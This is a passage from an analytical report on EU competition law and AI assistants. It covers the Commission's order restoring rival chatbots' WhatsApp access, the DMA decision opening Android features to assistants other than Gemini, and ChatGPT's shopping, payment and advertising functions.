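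Steptoe is more cautious. It accepts that the Commission can more easily condemn a company for withdrawing access than for never granting it, but expects the final decision to depend on whether access is indispensable or merely attractive, and on whether losing it eliminates effective competition. The Commission's description of the interface as "developed for and previously open to third parties" suggests that it plans to rely on the Android Auto ruling. That would be wise, because the Commission could easily lose under the stricter test, given that ChatGPT flourished without WhatsApp and Luzia now has its own app.

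### How a fee can work like a ban

Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, said the March fee was so high that it was "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*).

A per-message price that is negligible for an ordinary business can be ruinous for an assistant, because an assistant sends far more messages and earns far less from each. The following figures are invented and assume that one in 20 of the assistant's users pays €10 a month and the rest pay nothing.

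| | Restaurant | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to each customer a month | 3 | 200 |
| Income per customer a month | €40 | €0.50 |
| Cost at 1 cent a message | €0.03 | €2.00 |
| Cost as a share of income | under 0.1% | 400% |

The assistant would lose €1.50 a month on the average user before paying for any computing. Its losses would grow with use, so it would have to discourage its heaviest users. A fee of 5 cents per user would take only a tenth of its income. This may be why Poke told Ferrari and Crofts that it would accept "reasonable" charges but preferred to pay per user.

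Meta AI does not face the same problem. If Meta charged its own assistant the full fee, the money would only move from one part of Meta to another.

Luzia's experience is the best evidence for Meta. Luzia stayed on WhatsApp while its bill rose to over $1 million a month, which shows that a fee doesn't have to drive an assistant out. But it paid those bills before Meta AI came to WhatsApp in Europe, so it was not competing there with an assistant that had no such bill. To prove its point in the main case, the Commission will need to compare the March fee with what a well-run assistant earns and spends.

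### Strained systems and free riders

Meta also says that chatbots strained WhatsApp, which it had not designed for them, according to Law360's *EU Moves To Block Meta's WhatsApp Restriction On AI Rivals*. The strain could become a real problem, given how fast Luzia's traffic grew. But at the time of the ban, chatbots' messages made up less than 1% of the total by the Italian authority's count, as reported in *WhatsApp ordered by Italy to suspend ban on AI chatbots* (Ferrari, Hirst and Crofts, 2025).

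The ban's design further weakens the argument. It depended on what a company offered, regardless of how many messages it sent, so a busy airline's customer-service bot could stay while a new assistant with 50 users could not. A cap on messages, or a fee that covered Meta's costs, would have dealt with the strain directly.

Meta's third reply is that the order is unfair. ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) reports that when the Commission issued the order, Meta complained that OpenAI and other very large companies could now use a paid product for free, and called this "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". Meta has a point about OpenAI, which gets the same free access as Poke and hardly needs it. But Meta itself had let every business send service messages for free since 2024. The Commission adopted Meta's old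 price rather than work out a fair one, which might have taken many months. A price of zero will be harder to defend if the order lasts for years and the assistants' traffic multiplies.

The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee gave them meaningful access.

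### Harm that a later ruling could not undo

The order can last until June 2029, because the Commission may need that long to finish its investigation. A start-up with money for 18 months cannot wait three years for a ruling in its favour. Even if it survived, people might have settled on Meta AI by then. Ribera warned that the market could have tipped, as other digital markets had. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) reasoned similarly that consumers rarely change their habits, so a rival that returned late would struggle to win them over.

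Wrongly holding back would also have risked more harm than wrongly issuing the order. If the order turns out to be wrong, Meta will have lost some fees and carried some extra traffic, a modest and measurable loss for a company with a turnover of €152 billion in 2024. But if the Commission had wrongly held back, some of Meta's rivals might no longer exist, and fining Meta later would not restore them. This difference seems the strongest argument for acting early, at least while the order requires Meta only to resume something it was already doing.

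It is less obvious that Meta was about to take over the market, because ChatGPT was the leading assistant worldwide and Meta was trying to catch up. Free access to WhatsApp helps start-ups challenge both companies, but it also gives ChatGPT another way to extend its lead. Meta can reasonably question whether a market with several strong assistants could be damaged beyond repair.

European judges have been sceptical of such orders before. In 2001 the Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health, a company that sold data on medicines. According to Steptoe, a court suspended them within months because it seriously doubted the Commission's legal reasoning and thought the harm could be repaired. The Commission did not use the power again until 2019, against the chipmaker Broadcom.

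Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. By early December the court had not announced a ruling or a suspension, so Meta still had to comply. If it doesn't, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover (about €15 billion, based on 2024 figures) and add penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover (about €21 million on the same basis) for each day of delay.

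Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) describes the appeal as a test of whether the Commission's existing powers are adequate for fast-moving markets. But a victory for the Commission would establish only that it could act at this stage. In the main case, it must still prove to the full standard that WhatsApp is dominant, that both the ban and the fee unlawfully excluded rivals, and that Meta had no good justification for either.

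### How power over messages becomes power over the agent

Leveraging means using power in one market to gain an advantage in another. WhatsApp's power comes from its network of users, which an assistant does not inherently have. By keeping rival assistants out of WhatsApp, Meta can give its own assistant some of the advantage of a network that people joined for other reasons.

Suppose a rival assistant is worth €10 a month to someone and Meta AI is worth €8. Being able to use an assistant inside WhatsApp adds €3 for convenience. If both are on WhatsApp, the rival is worth €13 and Meta AI €11, so the person picks the rival. If Meta bans the rival from WhatsApp, the rival is worth only €10, and the person picks Meta AI although it is the worse assistant. Charging the rival a fee has the same result if it forces the rival to raise this person's price by more than €2 a month.

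The example also shows the limit of leveraging. A rival worth €12 without WhatsApp would win despite the ban, and ChatGPT may be in that position for many people. The ban hurts most when a rival is only slightly better, or is new and has not yet had the chance to improve.

A small early advantage can grow, because an assistant learns more about people the more they use it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in April 2025 that he doubted people would use several assistants for the same kind of activity. He expected to spend at least a year building Meta AI's user base before concentrating on making money from it. If he is right that people will settle on one assistant for their private lives, the company that owns their messaging app has an excellent chance of supplying it.

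Three months after the Commission's order, Meta moved from an assistant that mostly answers questions to Muse, an agent that also spends the user's money. Leveraging WhatsApp matters more with such an agent, because Meta would influence which shops and plumbers get the user's business as well as which assistant the user talks to.

WhatsApp gives Muse less of an advantage in the United States than it could elsewhere. Over 100 million Americans use WhatsApp, but Meta concedes that Apple's iMessage is the main messaging app there. In Brazil, 99% of smartphone owners have WhatsApp. If Meta put Muse in WhatsApp, many people in such countries would first encounter Muse in an app they already use all day. Tencent has already built its agent into WeChat in China.

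In June 2026 Meta also announced the Meta Business Agent, which answers customers on behalf of businesses on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. If Meta connected it to Muse, Muse could ask a shop's Business Agent for a discount on a dishwasher, and Meta's software would be negotiating for both the buyer and the shop. Both would have to trust Meta not to use what one had told its agent to help the other, and not to settle on the price that earned Meta the most.

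The Commission's order would do little about this. It restores the old terms, which treat an outside assistant as a business that chats with its own customers. Those terms do not entitle Poke to message a plumber from its user's WhatsApp account, or to appear in the search bar beside Meta AI. The Digital Markets Act does not require this access either, because its rule on opening up messaging services covers rival messengers, not AI assistants, according to Steptoe. Meta could therefore fully comply with the order and still let Muse do things in WhatsApp that no rival agent can.

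## Android and the EU's rules for gatekeepers

On Android phones, Google has an advantage much like the one Meta has on WhatsApp. Its assistant, Gemini, can read the screen and operate other apps in ways that rival assistants cannot. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rivals the same access, mostly by August 2027. Unlike the WhatsApp order, which rests on ordinary competition law, this order rests on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which applies only to services that the Commission has designated.

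### Who counts as a gatekeeper

The DMA covers ten kinds of "core platform services": search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing, online advertising and "online intermediation services", which include marketplaces and app stores. The Commission designates a company for particular services. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) lists Google's as Search, Play, Maps, YouTube, Android, Chrome, Shopping and advertising, but not Gemini.

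Under Article 3, a gatekeeper has a significant impact on the EU market, runs a service that is an important route between businesses and their customers, and holds a secure and lasting position. The DMA presumes all this when a company passes three numerical tests:

- The company has had an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the service in at least three member states.
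- The service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and at least 10,000 business users a year.
- The service has reached both of those user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

A company that meets the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months. The Commission then has 45 working days to designate it as a gatekeeper, and the duties apply six months after designation. A company can argue that it is not a gatekeeper even though it meets the thresholds. After a market investigation, the Commission can also designate a company that does not meet them.

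Article 6 contains the duties that matter most for agents. Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own products above similar products from other companies. Ranking includes a virtual assistant's choice of a single result, so a designated provider could not avoid the rule by showing its user only one product. Article 6(7) requires the owner of a designated operating system or virtual assistant to give other companies, free of charge, the same access to its features as its own services have. Article 6(9) gives users the right to move their data elsewhere, free of charge and continuously, which could make it easier to change agents. Article 6(10) gives businesses a similar right to the data generated by their own use of the service.

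These duties would only partly prevent steering. If an agent recommends a worse dishwasher because an independent seller pays its provider €5, the provider is not favouring its own product. Article 6(5) also requires fair and non-discriminatory ranking conditions, which the Commission might use against such payments, but its case would be harder to make.

### From Google Shopping to a ban

The ban on self-preferencing grew out of a case about price-comparison websites. In 2010 the Commission began investigating how Google's search engine treated them. Google showed its own comparison service in a box with pictures at the top of the page, while its algorithms pushed rivals so far down that even the highest-ranked one appeared, on average, on page four. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017. Scott Morton credits this case with establishing self-preferencing as an antitrust violation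 in Europe. Google lost its last appeal in September 2024, nearly 14 years after the investigation began.

Competition law required the Commission to define the market, prove that Google dominated it and show that Google's conduct could harm competition. Under Article 6(5) of the DMA, the Commission has to show only that a designated service ranks its owner's products more favourably. The drawback of this simpler test is that the DMA leaves little room for defences like Kakao Mobility's argument that favouring certain drivers got passengers a taxi sooner.

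The European Commission opened a case on Google Search under the new rule in March 2024, 18 days after Google's duties took effect. In 2025 Google maintained that the measures it had already taken were enough. The Commission disagreed in *Case DMA.100193* (2026), decided on 23 July, and found that Google Search favoured Google's own services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, translation, sports results and games. Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) reports fines of €460 million for this breach and €430 million over Google's app store.

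The case took two years and four months, compared with more than six and a half years for the Google Shopping decision. The fine equals about half a day of revenue for Google's parent company, Alphabet, so it is unlikely to change much by itself. But the Commission also gave Google 60 days, until about 21 September 2026, to treat competing services fairly. If Google does not comply, the Commission can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or roughly $50 million, for each day of delay.

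### What Gemini can do and other assistants cannot

The Android decision came from a specification procedure, in which the Commission spells out what a general duty requires of one company. The decision is binding, but the Commission did not accuse Google of breaking the DMA or fine it. The Commission opened the procedure in January 2026, with six months to finish it, and published draft measures in April.

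The decision covers 11 Android features, according to the European Commission's guide to the measures, *Alphabet specification proceedings*. The right-hand column below shows for which features Google may insist on certifying an assistant first.

| Feature | What a rival assistant cannot do without it | Certification? |
|---|---|---|
| **Voice and button activation** | | |
| Long press on the home button | Open on top of another app and use what is on the screen | No |
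| Always-on wake phrase | Respond to a spoken phrase when the screen is off | No |
| **Screen and device context** | | |
| Central access to stored app data | Search the data of many apps at once | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Offer help unprompted, such as a flight number during a call | Yes |
| Ambient data | Use the live microphone, camera, screen and speakers as Google's services do | No |
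| **Actions** | | |
| Structured integration | Have an app carry out a defined task, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Screen automation | Work through several steps in an app by itself | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as Bluetooth | Yes |
| **Models and computing power** | | |
| Built-in models | Rely on the phone's own AI models as much as Google's services can | No |
| Own models on the phone | Run its own model under the same conditions as Google's | No |
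| Background execution | Keep working reliably while the user does something else | No |

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) counts 12 features, down from 13 in the draft. It treats integration with Google's own apps as a feature that survived under a new name. The Commission's list has no separate entry for this, but it puts access to Gmail, Calendar, Maps and several other Google apps under structured integration. 11 is therefore the correct count for the final decision, and the disagreement is mostly about labels.

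The way an assistant is activated affects which one people use all day. Scott Morton explains that Android phones listen for "Hey Google" on a dedicated chip that Google has kept closed to other companies. A cook with wet hands can therefore ask Gemini to convert a measurement, but has to wash and dry them before asking another assistant. Pressing the home button also gives Google's tools the contents of the screen, so a person looking at a dishwasher on their phone can ask whether it would fit under a worktop without naming the model.

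Context matters more for a personal agent. Android's AppSearch is a central index of data from different apps. Only the default assistant can use it, and only one assistant can be the default, so someone who wants Gemini for directions and another agent for shopping cannot give both this access. Under the decision, Google can no longer reserve this access for the default assistant.

Android gives assistants two ways to act in apps, both similar to methods used in China. In structured integration, which resembles WeChat's system for Xiaowei, the app's developer defines the tasks an assistant may request. In screen automation, which is closer to ByteDance's Doubao, the assistant imitates a user's taps. Gemini does this in a separate virtual window, so it can fill a supermarket basket while the phone's owner reads the news.

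The order binds Google and does not govern what other companies allow in their apps. The European Commission says that both the app and the user choose which tasks to make available through structured integration, but it mentions only the user's consent for screen automation. An assistant could therefore still tap through a shop's app even if the shop offers no structured tasks. Whether the shop may block it, as Amazon blocks Muse on the web, is a separate legal question.

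Without access to models on the phone, a rival has to send more of its work to the cloud. That makes it slower and useless without a connection, and more private data leaves the phone, as happened with Doubao. Opening the phone's models to rivals could therefore improve privacy, although rivals would not have to use them.

Google must provide all 11 features free of charge on every make of Android phone, and they must work as well for rivals as for Google. When Google adds a function to one of them, it must give rivals the function at the same time as its own services. But Article 6(7) requires only equal access, so a start-up whose planned agent needs something Gemini does not use has no claim to it under that article.

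### The certificate

The decision calls the five features that may require a certificate "restricted features." These matter most for a personal agent. Without a certificate, an assistant could still respond to its own wake phrase and explain what is on the screen, but it could not search across apps or order groceries.

Checking assistants before they get this access makes sense because an agent that can operate a banking app and read every message is dangerous if the company behind it is careless, and most users cannot judge which companies are careful. Google may set conditions on privacy, security and the integrity of the phone, but not commercial ones. The conditions must be objective and apply equally to everyone, and each applicant must get an answer within four weeks.

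Google has a conflict of interest because it competes with the companies that apply for certification. Independent bodies can also certify assistants, but Wolters Kluwer notes that Google approves those bodies, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could seriously harm users. The decision does not specify how strong that evidence must be.

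If Google certifies a careless assistant, Android's reputation suffers and Gemini has a new competitor. If it refuses a good one, Gemini keeps some users and few people outside the rejected company will notice. Even an honest reviewer at Google would therefore have more reasons to refuse than to approve. Precise conditions would reduce this problem, but one condition is that an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". No agent resists every attack, so certification depends on what counts as adequate.

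A partial solution would be to put Gemini through the same tests and publish the results. Google would then have little basis for calling a rival too dangerous if that rival resisted as many attacks as Gemini did.

Wolters Kluwer finds the certificate hard to reconcile with the Commission's March 2025 decision on connecting devices to Apple's iPhones. The Commission held that a gatekeeper could not choose who benefits from Article 6(7), and that distrust of other companies was no justification because nobody could verify it. Wolters Kluwer thinks the most likely explanation is that the Commission considers agents riskier than connected devices. That seems right, since a faulty agent with access to a bank account can do more damage than a faulty pair of headphones. But while the added risk is a reason to have certificates, it doesn't justify giving Google so much control over them.

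### What changed between April and July

Google got more time. Scott Morton gives 1 January 2027 as the draft's deadline for most of the activation and context features. The final dates are later:

- By 1 February 2027 Google must publish draft conditions for certificates.
- By 1 May 2027 it must publish the final conditions and start accepting applications.
- By 1 August 2027 the features must work, or earlier if Android 18 comes out sooner.
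- By 1 August 2028 a phone must be able to listen for several companies' wake phrases at once.

A start-up that applies on the first possible day should have its answer by 29 May, about two months before the features have to be ready. If Google refuses, the start-up could lose half of that time fixing the problem and reapplying.

The last date on the list, for allowing several wake phrases, is the most disappointing, because this feature would make it easy to use more than one agent. Until then, many people may get used to calling on a single assistant. If Scott Morton is right that AI services could tip quickly, a delay of a few months also matters more in this market than in most.

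The draft had already allowed Google to set eligibility criteria, but the July decision turned them into a full certification system. The European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* describes a plan to let any app contribute to the phone's proactive suggestions. The final decision lets an AI company build its own suggestions but drops the separate right to contribute to the phone's.

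Outsiders will also see less of what Google does. The draft required Google to prepare public versions of all its progress reports, some of them monthly. The final decision requires this only for the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others. Wolters Kluwer adds that several measures now require only that rivals can achieve a certain result, instead of requiring a specific programming interface that other companies could have tested themselves. This gives Google's engineers useful freedom, but rivals and the Commission will find it harder to tell whether Google has complied.

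The draft had a similar weakness. Wolters Kluwer's *All for One and One for None* points out that the Android draft described the parts of the wake-phrase system without saying how well they had to perform, whereas in the Apple case the Commission had set measurable speeds for a Wi-Fi feature. If Gemini answers in half a second and a rival takes two seconds, people will notice long before a regulator has proved the cause.

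### The search data

On the same day, the Commission specified how Google must share search data under Article 6(11). From January 2027, eligible search engines can buy anonymised records of what people typed, which results they saw and what they clicked. AI chatbots with search functions also qualify if they meet conditions such as having 50,000 monthly users in the EU, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on search data. Google had wanted to exclude them, and its earlier offer had removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries. Recipients may use the data to improve their search but not to train general-purpose AI models. The price normally covers Google's cost of sharing plus a reasonable return. An agent that searches better could find a small dishwasher shop that it would otherwise miss, so the decision may help sellers as well as Google's rivals.

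### Is it safe to open a phone to several agents?

Google appealed against both decisions in September 2026. Its competition director, Oliver Bethell, said they would "weaken vital security protections on Android" and expose people's private searches without enough anonymisation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Google also says Android is already open. It asked the court to suspend the search-data order while the case continues, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

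The concern about searches is serious, because people search for illnesses they have told nobody about. The Commission's method removes names, account details and exact times to make it hard to link one person's queries. It also deletes queries with rare words, such as a street address, and places each user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Recipients must not try to identify anyone, and auditors check them every year. These measures should prevent most of the harm Google describes. Google's complaint that users have not consented is harder to answer, because the scheme relies on anonymisation instead of asking them.

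On Android, Gemini already has deep access to the phone, so the decision raises the narrower question of how much risk each additional company adds. Scott Morton thinks the privacy argument fails, at least when Apple makes it, because users ask for an assistant that reads their email, and the phone's maker can set standards for other companies. Her reply is convincing for a company that meets strict standards, but less convincing for users who tap "allow" without reading and for the friends whose messages they share.

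Apple (2026) raised a more specific problem in its response to the draft, which is that assistants can record people by accident. If each wake phrase set off an assistant by mistake once a week, a phone that listens for three phrases would make three accidental recordings a week, and three companies might receive one each. The certificates do not address this, because neither wake phrases nor the live microphone is a restricted feature. Users must consent and EU privacy law applies, but nobody has to test how often an assistant starts listening when it shouldn't. The problem is real, although Apple has an interest in the outcome because Article 6(7) also applies to the iPhone.

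The American think tank ITIF (2026) objects that the general measures amount to "public utility regulation" and would reduce the incentive to innovate. If Google spends a year developing a feature and has to give it to OpenAI for free on the day Gemini gets it, Google gains less from the work. Scott Morton expects the measures to strengthen the incentive overall, because start-ups and their investors would know that start-ups could reach Android users in Europe. Both effects are plausible. The loss to Google is probably larger for expensive features that only an operating system's owner can build, and smaller for access to a button.

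In June 2026 Apple announced that its new AI version of Siri would not come to European iPhones and iPads with that year's system update, and blamed the DMA. If the delay lasts long, the DMA will have left Europeans with iPhones fewer assistants to choose from, although it was meant to give them more choice. The new Siri also uses a version of Google's Gemini model. Scott Morton wants a separate investigation of Apple's contract with Google, because it could strengthen Google's position on the iPhone while the Commission is reducing Google's control over Android.

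Even full access to Android would not put every assistant in the same position, because phone makers may still choose which one is preinstalled as the default and charge for the placement. The DMA's record with web browsers and search suggests that defaults are powerful. A University of Antwerp analysis, described in PPC Land's *EU forces 90% dominant Google to share its search data*, found that the law's remedies had moved about six million EU users to Firefox. That is little more than 1% of the EU's population, and Google still had about 90% of the search market.

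### Could the DMA cover a stand-alone agent?

The Android decision regulates the phone, but the Commission has not designated Gemini itself under the DMA. The ban on self-preferencing applies when someone looks for a hotel on Google Search, but it does not clearly apply when they ask the Gemini app. The same gap exists for an agent from a company that owns no operating system. The Commission has designated ChatGPT under a different EU law, the Digital Services Act, but that designation does not impose the DMA's duties.

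The DMA's definition of a virtual assistant can cover AI agents without much difficulty. It describes software that processes requests, including written ones, and uses them to give access to other services or control connected devices. The software does not have to be part of a phone or a smart speaker. An agent that books taxis and buys kettles fits this definition well, more so than a chatbot that only answers questions.

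An agent might also count as a search engine. In the search-data decision, the Commission treated AI chatbots with search functions as online search engines. It also provided for recipients large enough to be gatekeepers, who may have to pay more. It would be inconsistent to treat such a chatbot as a search engine when it receives Google's data but not when the Commission considers designating it as a gatekeeper.

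An agent's category affects which duties follow. It also affects whether the agent reaches 10,000 business users, because the DMA's annex counts business users differently for each kind of service.

| Category | Businesses that count | Does Article 6(7) apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistant | Developers who have made something available through it | Yes |
| Search engine | Businesses whose websites it indexes | No |
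| Online intermediation service | Businesses that list items or make sales through it | No |

If an agent like Muse, which uses shops' ordinary websites, were classed as a virtual assistant, it could serve 100 million people and still have very few business users, because most shops have built nothing for it. It would easily pass the test as a search engine if it had its own index, but then the Commission could not use Article 6(7) to make it work with rivals' products. Classing it as an intermediation service is also difficult, because that category requires a contract between the provider and the businesses. A shop that supports the agent's commerce protocol may have such a contract, but a shop that the agent simply visits does not. An agent could therefore take a large share of a shop's customers without the shop counting as its business user.

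Timing is a bigger problem. If an agent launched in the EU in January 2027 and reached both user thresholds that year, it would pass the three-year test only at the end of 2029. Notification can then take two months, designation 45 working days and preparation six months, so its provider would first have to obey the duties in about November 2030, nearly four years after the launch. By then, the agent might have four years of data on a user's purchases and habits, and it would matter a great deal how much of that the user could take elsewhere under Article 6(9).

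The Commission could act sooner by opening a market investigation, which it should try to finish within 12 months. It may designate a company that does not yet have an entrenched position but will foreseeably gain one soon. In such cases, Article 17 lets it impose only some of the gatekeeper duties. The Commission could require a fast-growing agent to work with other companies' products and let users take their data elsewhere. To forbid the agent to favour its provider's own products, it would have to wait until the agent was entrenched or bring a case under ordinary competition law, as it did over WhatsApp.

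## ChatGPT: a general assistant that adds shops, payments and advertising

Google, Meta and Amazon could each promote an agent through a product people already used, such as a phone, a messaging app or a shop. OpenAI started with ChatGPT, a chatbot that answered questions. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. Since 2025, the company has added shopping results, a checkout, other companies' apps, advertising and an agent that can pay by card.

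| Function | Launch | Who pays OpenAI | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping results | April 2025 | Nobody directly | Expanded in March 2026 |
| Instant Checkout | 29 September 2025 | Shops, by commission | Dropped in March 2026, except perhaps for approved partners |
| Other companies' apps | October 2025 | Not settled at launch | Expanded |
| Advertising | 9 February 2026 | Advertisers | Available in 89 countries |
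| Dots (personal agents) | 29 September 2026 | Subscribers | On most paid plans worldwide |
| ChatGPT Wallet | 13 November 2026 | Subscribers, with no commission for now | US Pro subscribers only |

### A checkout that few shops wanted

At first, people who found a product in ChatGPT followed a link and bought it on the shop's website. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) announced Instant Checkout, which put a "Buy" button in the chat. Americans could buy single items from Etsy sellers, and OpenAI said that over a million Shopify shops would follow soon. The shop took the payment, delivered the goods and handled returns. It also paid OpenAI a commission, which The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* puts at 4%.

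The million shops never joined ChatGPT's Instant Checkout. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch* reports that in early March 2026, Shopify's president counted only about a dozen merchants selling through AI tools of any kind. OpenAI removed the feature on 4 March, according to Forrester, although TechInformed found that OpenAI's documentation still offered it to approved partners. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) said on 24 March that the first version had not been flexible enough and that shops could now use their own checkouts.

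The commission was probably a large part of the problem. A shop that makes €5 of profit on a €100 sale would have paid €4 of it to OpenAI. Customers hesitated too. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports that the conversion rate for Walmart purchases was three times lower inside ChatGPT than when ChatGPT sent people to Walmart's website. Some of that gap may exist because Walmart customers often want to buy many items together, and Instant Checkout at first handled only one item at a time.

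Shops may not always be able to resist such a fee. They refused when ChatGPT brought them very few orders, so they lost almost nothing by refusing.

OpenAI also kept the recommendation, which is the part of the purchase that matters most for competition between shops. Since March 2026, people have been able to upload a photo of a chair they like, see similar ones side by side and narrow them down in conversation. Target, Sephora, Best Buy and other retailers send OpenAI their product data for this, and Shopify sends its merchants' data automatically.

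When OpenAI published its ranking rule with Instant Checkout, it said that it did not prefer products with Instant Checkout and that the commission had no influence on product results. But when several shops sold the same product, it ranked them partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout. These statements can both be true because choosing a product and choosing who sells it are separate steps. For a branded dishwasher, though, the second step decides which shop gets the sale. OpenAI's reason was that buying in the chat is easier for the user, much as Kakao Mobility said that its dispatch rule got passengers a taxi sooner. This is a fair reason, but the shops that benefited also paid OpenAI a commission.

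### Apps, dots and a wallet

Apps let other companies offer their services inside ChatGPT. Tech Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Superapp Is a Bid to Own Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes a June 2026 redesign that combined agents, coding and apps such as Booking.com and Canva in a "superapp". Walmart's ChatGPT app lets customers link their Walmart account, collect loyalty rewards and pay through Walmart.

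These apps resemble WeChat's mini-programs, but they run on the open Model Context Protocol, whereas a manual written for WeChat's agent works only in WeChat. A company that has built an app for ChatGPT can therefore reuse much of the work for a rival assistant. The company still depends on OpenAI to suggest its app when someone asks ChatGPT for a hotel without naming a brand.

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026. Each dot has its own cloud computer, connects to over 4,000 apps and learns its user's preferences over time, according to *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's announcement. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and to the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. In one example from that announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television its user bought a few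 weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, requests a refund. This is a real benefit, because few people would check the price of a television they already own.

At first dots had no wallet of their own. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes how a purchase works since November:

1. The user adds a card once.
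2. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as a fingerprint or Face ID.
3. The card network issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date.
4. The shop charges the token, and neither the shop nor the agent sees the real card details.

Shops can accept this payment with their existing systems, so OpenAI no longer has to persuade them one by one. It relies instead on American Express, Mastercard and Visa, which already have agreements with shops. OpenAI takes no commission for now, and because it may have no contract with the shop, it loses the obvious way to charge one.

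OpenAI does not plan to keep the fingerprint check for every purchase. It expects people to hand over purchases entirely and only set limits on spending, categories or time periods. Someone who allows €200 a week for groceries would then have no chance to reject a particular order.

Shops can still block the agent. Constantin reports that United Airlines said it would stop agents from booking tickets, and that Amazon stops them from buying in its shop. Amazon does so even though, according to Forrester, it announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026. Such an investment might still give an agent's provider a reason to favour the shop in its recommendations.

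OpenAI has also begun to serve sellers. Its *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT* describes how companies can claim a profile, correct their information and see how people engage with them in ChatGPT. Eligible American firms can also create a Business Agent to talk to customers. All of this is free at launch, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Launches Businesses In ChatGPT, Letting Companies Claim Profiles*. If a dot asks a shop's Business Agent for a discount, OpenAI's software will act for both the buyer and the seller, as Meta's could with Muse.

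### Advertising, and a promise about answers

OpenAI published *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) on 16 January, before it showed the first advertisement. The company promised that advertisements would not influence answers and would always be separate and clearly labelled. It also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers, never to sell them users' data, not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and always to offer a paid plan without advertisements.

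OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. According to OpenAI's announcement of the test, *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* (2026), the company chooses advertisements by matching what advertisers have submitted with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the advertisements the user has reacted to. Someone looking for recipes may see an advertisement for a meal kit below the answer. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. OpenAI keeps advertisements out of conversations about health, mental health and politics, and does not show them to anyone it believes to be under 18.

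Advertising on ChatGPT grew quickly, reaching annualized revenue of $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Kitson (2026) describes its expansion into Europe that month in *ChatGPT ads are being rolled out to 31 European countries*. In September, Nichols (2026) reported in *Shopify becomes OpenAI’s first e-commerce partner with ChatGPT Ads integration* that American shops on Shopify could connect their storefronts and advertise directly. Over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

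At a rate of $1 billion a year, advertising brings in only about $1 for each person who uses ChatGPT without paying. A Go subscriber pays $96 a year and also sees advertisements. The comparison is rough because advertising had not reached every country by August, but it suggests that OpenAI has a strong reason to earn much more from each free user.

### What an outsider could check

Anyone can check that advertisements are labelled and that the Plus plan has no advertisements. Advertisers can see what data they receive, but nobody outside OpenAI can see what data the company keeps. A shop can also learn something about a visitor from a click on its advertisement. If the shop advertised only in conversations about moving house, it can guess that the visitor is moving.

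Testing whether money influences answers is harder. People on the Free plan can turn advertisements off in exchange for fewer messages a day. A researcher could therefore put the same shopping questions to two groups of new free accounts, one with advertisements and one without, and count how often each shop appears in the answers. The test would need many answers, because ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question. If a shop normally appeared in 30% of answers and advertising raised that to 35%, the researcher would need about 1,400 answers from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

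This experiment would still miss an influence that reached every account. If OpenAI improved a shop's ranking for everyone once the shop started to advertise, both groups would see the same skewed answers. An advertiser could test for that by switching its campaign on and off in randomly chosen weeks and recording how often unpaid answers mention its shop. A single shop has little reason to publish the result, especially if it benefits, so a trade body or consumer group would be better placed to organise the test.

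OpenAI's own evidence is thin. In March the company reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the advertisements. But people can keep trusting slightly biased answers for years, because they seldom see the better ones. A later section describes experiments on assistants instructed to favour sponsors, which show how such bias can look to users.

The promise to separate answers from advertisements is also narrow. It does not rule out a commission, a preference for shops that send good product data, or favorable treatment of an investor's shop. OpenAI addressed commissions in a separate statement when it launched Instant Checkout, and it would need to make a new one if it charged for purchases through dots.

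### What each kind of income rewards

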